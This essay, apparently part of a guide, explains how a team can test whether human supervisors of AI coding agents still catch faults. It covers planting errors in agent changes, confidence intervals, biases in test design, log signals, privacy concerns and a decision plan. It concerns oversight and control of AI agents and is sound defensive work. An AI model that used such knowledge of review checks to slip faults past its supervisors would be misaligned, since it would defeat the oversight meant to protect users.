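To test Ruth, a colleague can put a known fault into agent B's finished change before she reviews it. He works in a separate copy and keeps a list of the faults he plants, so that none can reach the shop. To test whether she checks the actions agents ask to take, he can change only the text of a request, as in Anthropic's test of approval prompts, where the dangerous command never ran.

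As with approval requests, he also has to count the correct changes Ruth rejects, because she could catch every planted error by rejecting all her agents' work.

### What 14 out of 20 means

Suppose Ruth catches 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. With another 20 errors of the same kind, she might catch 12 or 17. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of detection rates that are reasonably compatible with her result. For small samples, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

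(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share she caught (0.70), n is the number of planted errors (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula becomes

(0.70 + 0.096 ± 0.223) / 1.192

which gives about 48% to 85%. Ruth might miss half of such errors or only one in seven. The result is good enough to show that she doesn't catch nearly everything, but not to rank her against Colin if he caught 16.

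If Ruth caught 56 of 80 errors, the rate would still be 70%, but the interval would shrink to between 59% and 79%. Four times as many errors make the interval only about half as wide. The formula also assumes that the misses are independent. If all six misses in the original 20 happened on one afternoon when Ruth had a fever, they reflect that afternoon more than her usual work.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats a supervisor's failure to catch planted errors as direct evidence of degraded judgement, and suggests that such misses could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break disrupts little work, so one miss may be enough to justify it. But a single miss is weak evidence that someone's judgement has declined, because even a supervisor who catches 90% of errors will miss about two in 20.

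### When planted errors are too easy or too common

The interval accounts only for chance, not for differences between planted errors and real ones, which can easily arise. Airport screeners have to search for an unknown set of threats that vary in how visible they are, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*. A colleague can plant only the errors he thinks of, and he will think of the obvious ones first.

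Suppose Ruth catches 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. If 16 of the 20 planted errors are obvious, she will catch 78% of the planted errors on average. If only 30% of her agents' real errors are obvious, she will catch 48% of the real errors on average, so the test would overestimate her real catch rate by 30 percentage points.

The team's own history is the best source of realistic errors. Ruth's colleagues can reuse the deleted test for expired cards and the renamed field, and adapt mistakes from elsewhere, such as the fruit-fly laboratory's labels that could shift by one video frame. These sources still leave out mistakes that nobody has found. The team should report results for obvious and subtle errors separately.

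Planting too many errors also inflates the score. If agents make one serious error in every 200 changes and a colleague plants one in every ten, errors become about 20 times as common as usual, which gives Ruth much more reason to look. Airports use this effect deliberately, but they insert images all the time. If a team plants errors for three weeks and then stops, its supervisors will probably become less watchful again, and the score will no longer be accurate.

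Frequent planted errors could also make Ruth distrust agent B for faults it didn't cause, much as Bainbridge warned about artificial failures. Her colleague should therefore tell her at the end of each half-day which errors he planted. This also gives her feedback, but it may teach her to recognise his style, so different people should prepare the errors.

### Signs in the logs

Planted errors take work to prepare, but the tools already record much of what supervisors do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking how long reviews take, how often people disagree with the agent and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. The last measure is a new proposal. A team can also track how long a blocked agent waits for an answer. A worrying result on any of these measures could have a cause other than lost awareness.

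| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews of complex changes take no longer than reviews of simple ones | Ruth is skimming | She wrote good tests beforehand, and they do much of the checking |
| She refuses fewer requests late in the day | She is tired and agrees to everything | She corrected the plans in the morning, so the agents now make better requests |
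| She stops asking for more information about risky actions | She no longer thinks about them | The requests now contain what she used to ask for |
| Blocked agents wait longer for her answers | She has not noticed them | She saw the question and chose to finish her paragraph |

Like an approval rate, none of these signs can show by itself whether Ruth is overseeing the agents well, but they can help a colleague decide when to test her. If her reviews get shorter in the late afternoon, the colleague can schedule more of the random pauses then. If she answers the questions correctly, the shorter reviews are probably harmless.

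### Surveillance and working to the measure

Supervisors have good reason to dislike these tests, because a record of how long they look at each change is workplace surveillance, even if the team collects it to protect customers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that an employer could later use such data to evaluate staff, and leaves open how best to handle the risk.

The team can reduce the risk by collecting less data, since it doesn't need eye tracking or screen recordings to score 20 planted errors. Before the test, the team and its manager can agree in writing that the results will affect only workloads, tools and training, and never pay or dismissal. Each supervisor's results go to her and the colleague who ran her test, and both delete the details after the next round. The manager learns the team's total and any change in workload that follows. In a team of four,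 though, the manager can easily guess whose workload changed and why, so the agreement has to protect people even when the manager knows their scores.

Telling supervisors that a test is under way is fairer than testing them secretly, but it will also make them more careful, so they will probably catch more errors than usual. If they still miss too many, the result is more convincing than it would be from a secret test.

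The other objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming for it. If the manager rewards long reviews, Ruth can leave a change open without reading it. If he rewards caught errors, she may hunt for the kind her colleagues tend to plant, or neglect her document. Counting false alarms and checking progress on the document makes both harder to hide. Attaching no bonus to the score also helps, because Ruth then gains little by inflating it.

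### A three-week test plan

The test has to take place while the supervisor is doing their normal other work. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness among people operating unmanned vehicles fell by about 20% as workload rose. If a supervisor cleared their calendar for the test, the result could overstate their awareness on a normal day.

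Under the weekly plan described earlier, each member of the team supervises agents for seven half-days a week, or 21 in three weeks. The test could run as follows:

1. **Agree on the rules.** The team lists the failures and deadlines, and decides who will see the results.
2. **Prepare 20 errors for each person.** Colleagues base them on past mistakes, and make at least half of them subtle.
3. **Keep the usual work.** Everyone runs their normal number of agents, goes to their meetings and writes their documents.
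4. **Plant the errors at random.** They average about one per half-day, but some half-days have none and others have two.
5. **Pause ten times.** At random moments, a colleague pauses the agents, hides their windows and asks six questions.
6. **Score the results.** The team counts errors caught in time, sound changes rejected and questions answered correctly, and notes how much other work got done.

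If each error takes ten minutes to prepare, all 80 take a little over 13 hours, or about 3% of the team's working time. A team that can't spare that time could test only the people who oversee payment code.

The team also chooses its decision rules in advance. Suppose it wants supervisors to catch 90% of the planted errors.

| Result | What the team does |
| --- | --- |
| 18 to 20 caught | Keeps the workload, and tests again in six months or when the agents change substantially |
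| 15 to 17 caught | Plants 20 new errors, and treats fewer than 18 caught as too many misses |
| 14 or fewer caught | Takes away one agent or some of the other work, then tests again |
| Any missed error that would have caused irreversible harm | Blocks that action or requires a second person's approval, whatever the total |
| More than one in 20 sound changes rejected | Clarifies the plans and looks at what caused the false alarms |

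Under the first three rules, a supervisor who really catches 90% of such errors has about an 11% chance of losing an agent or other work unnecessarily, and one who catches only 70% has about a 5% chance of passing. The team can accept more unnecessary cuts than undeserved passes because running one fewer agent for a few weeks does little harm.

Ruth's answers during the pauses help the team choose a remedy. If she often doesn't know which agents are waiting, she needs better alerts or more frequent checks. If she knows what the agents did but not that it departed from their plans, the display should compare their work with the plans. If she answers well but still misses planted errors, she may need more time to review or more practice with that part of the code. She may also have spotted an error but been unable to reject the change.

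If the supervisor still catches 14 or fewer with a single agent and half her usual other work, the team should stop counting her review as a safeguard for that kind of change. Until a later test gives a better result, the team should block the riskiest actions and have someone without other duties review the rest.
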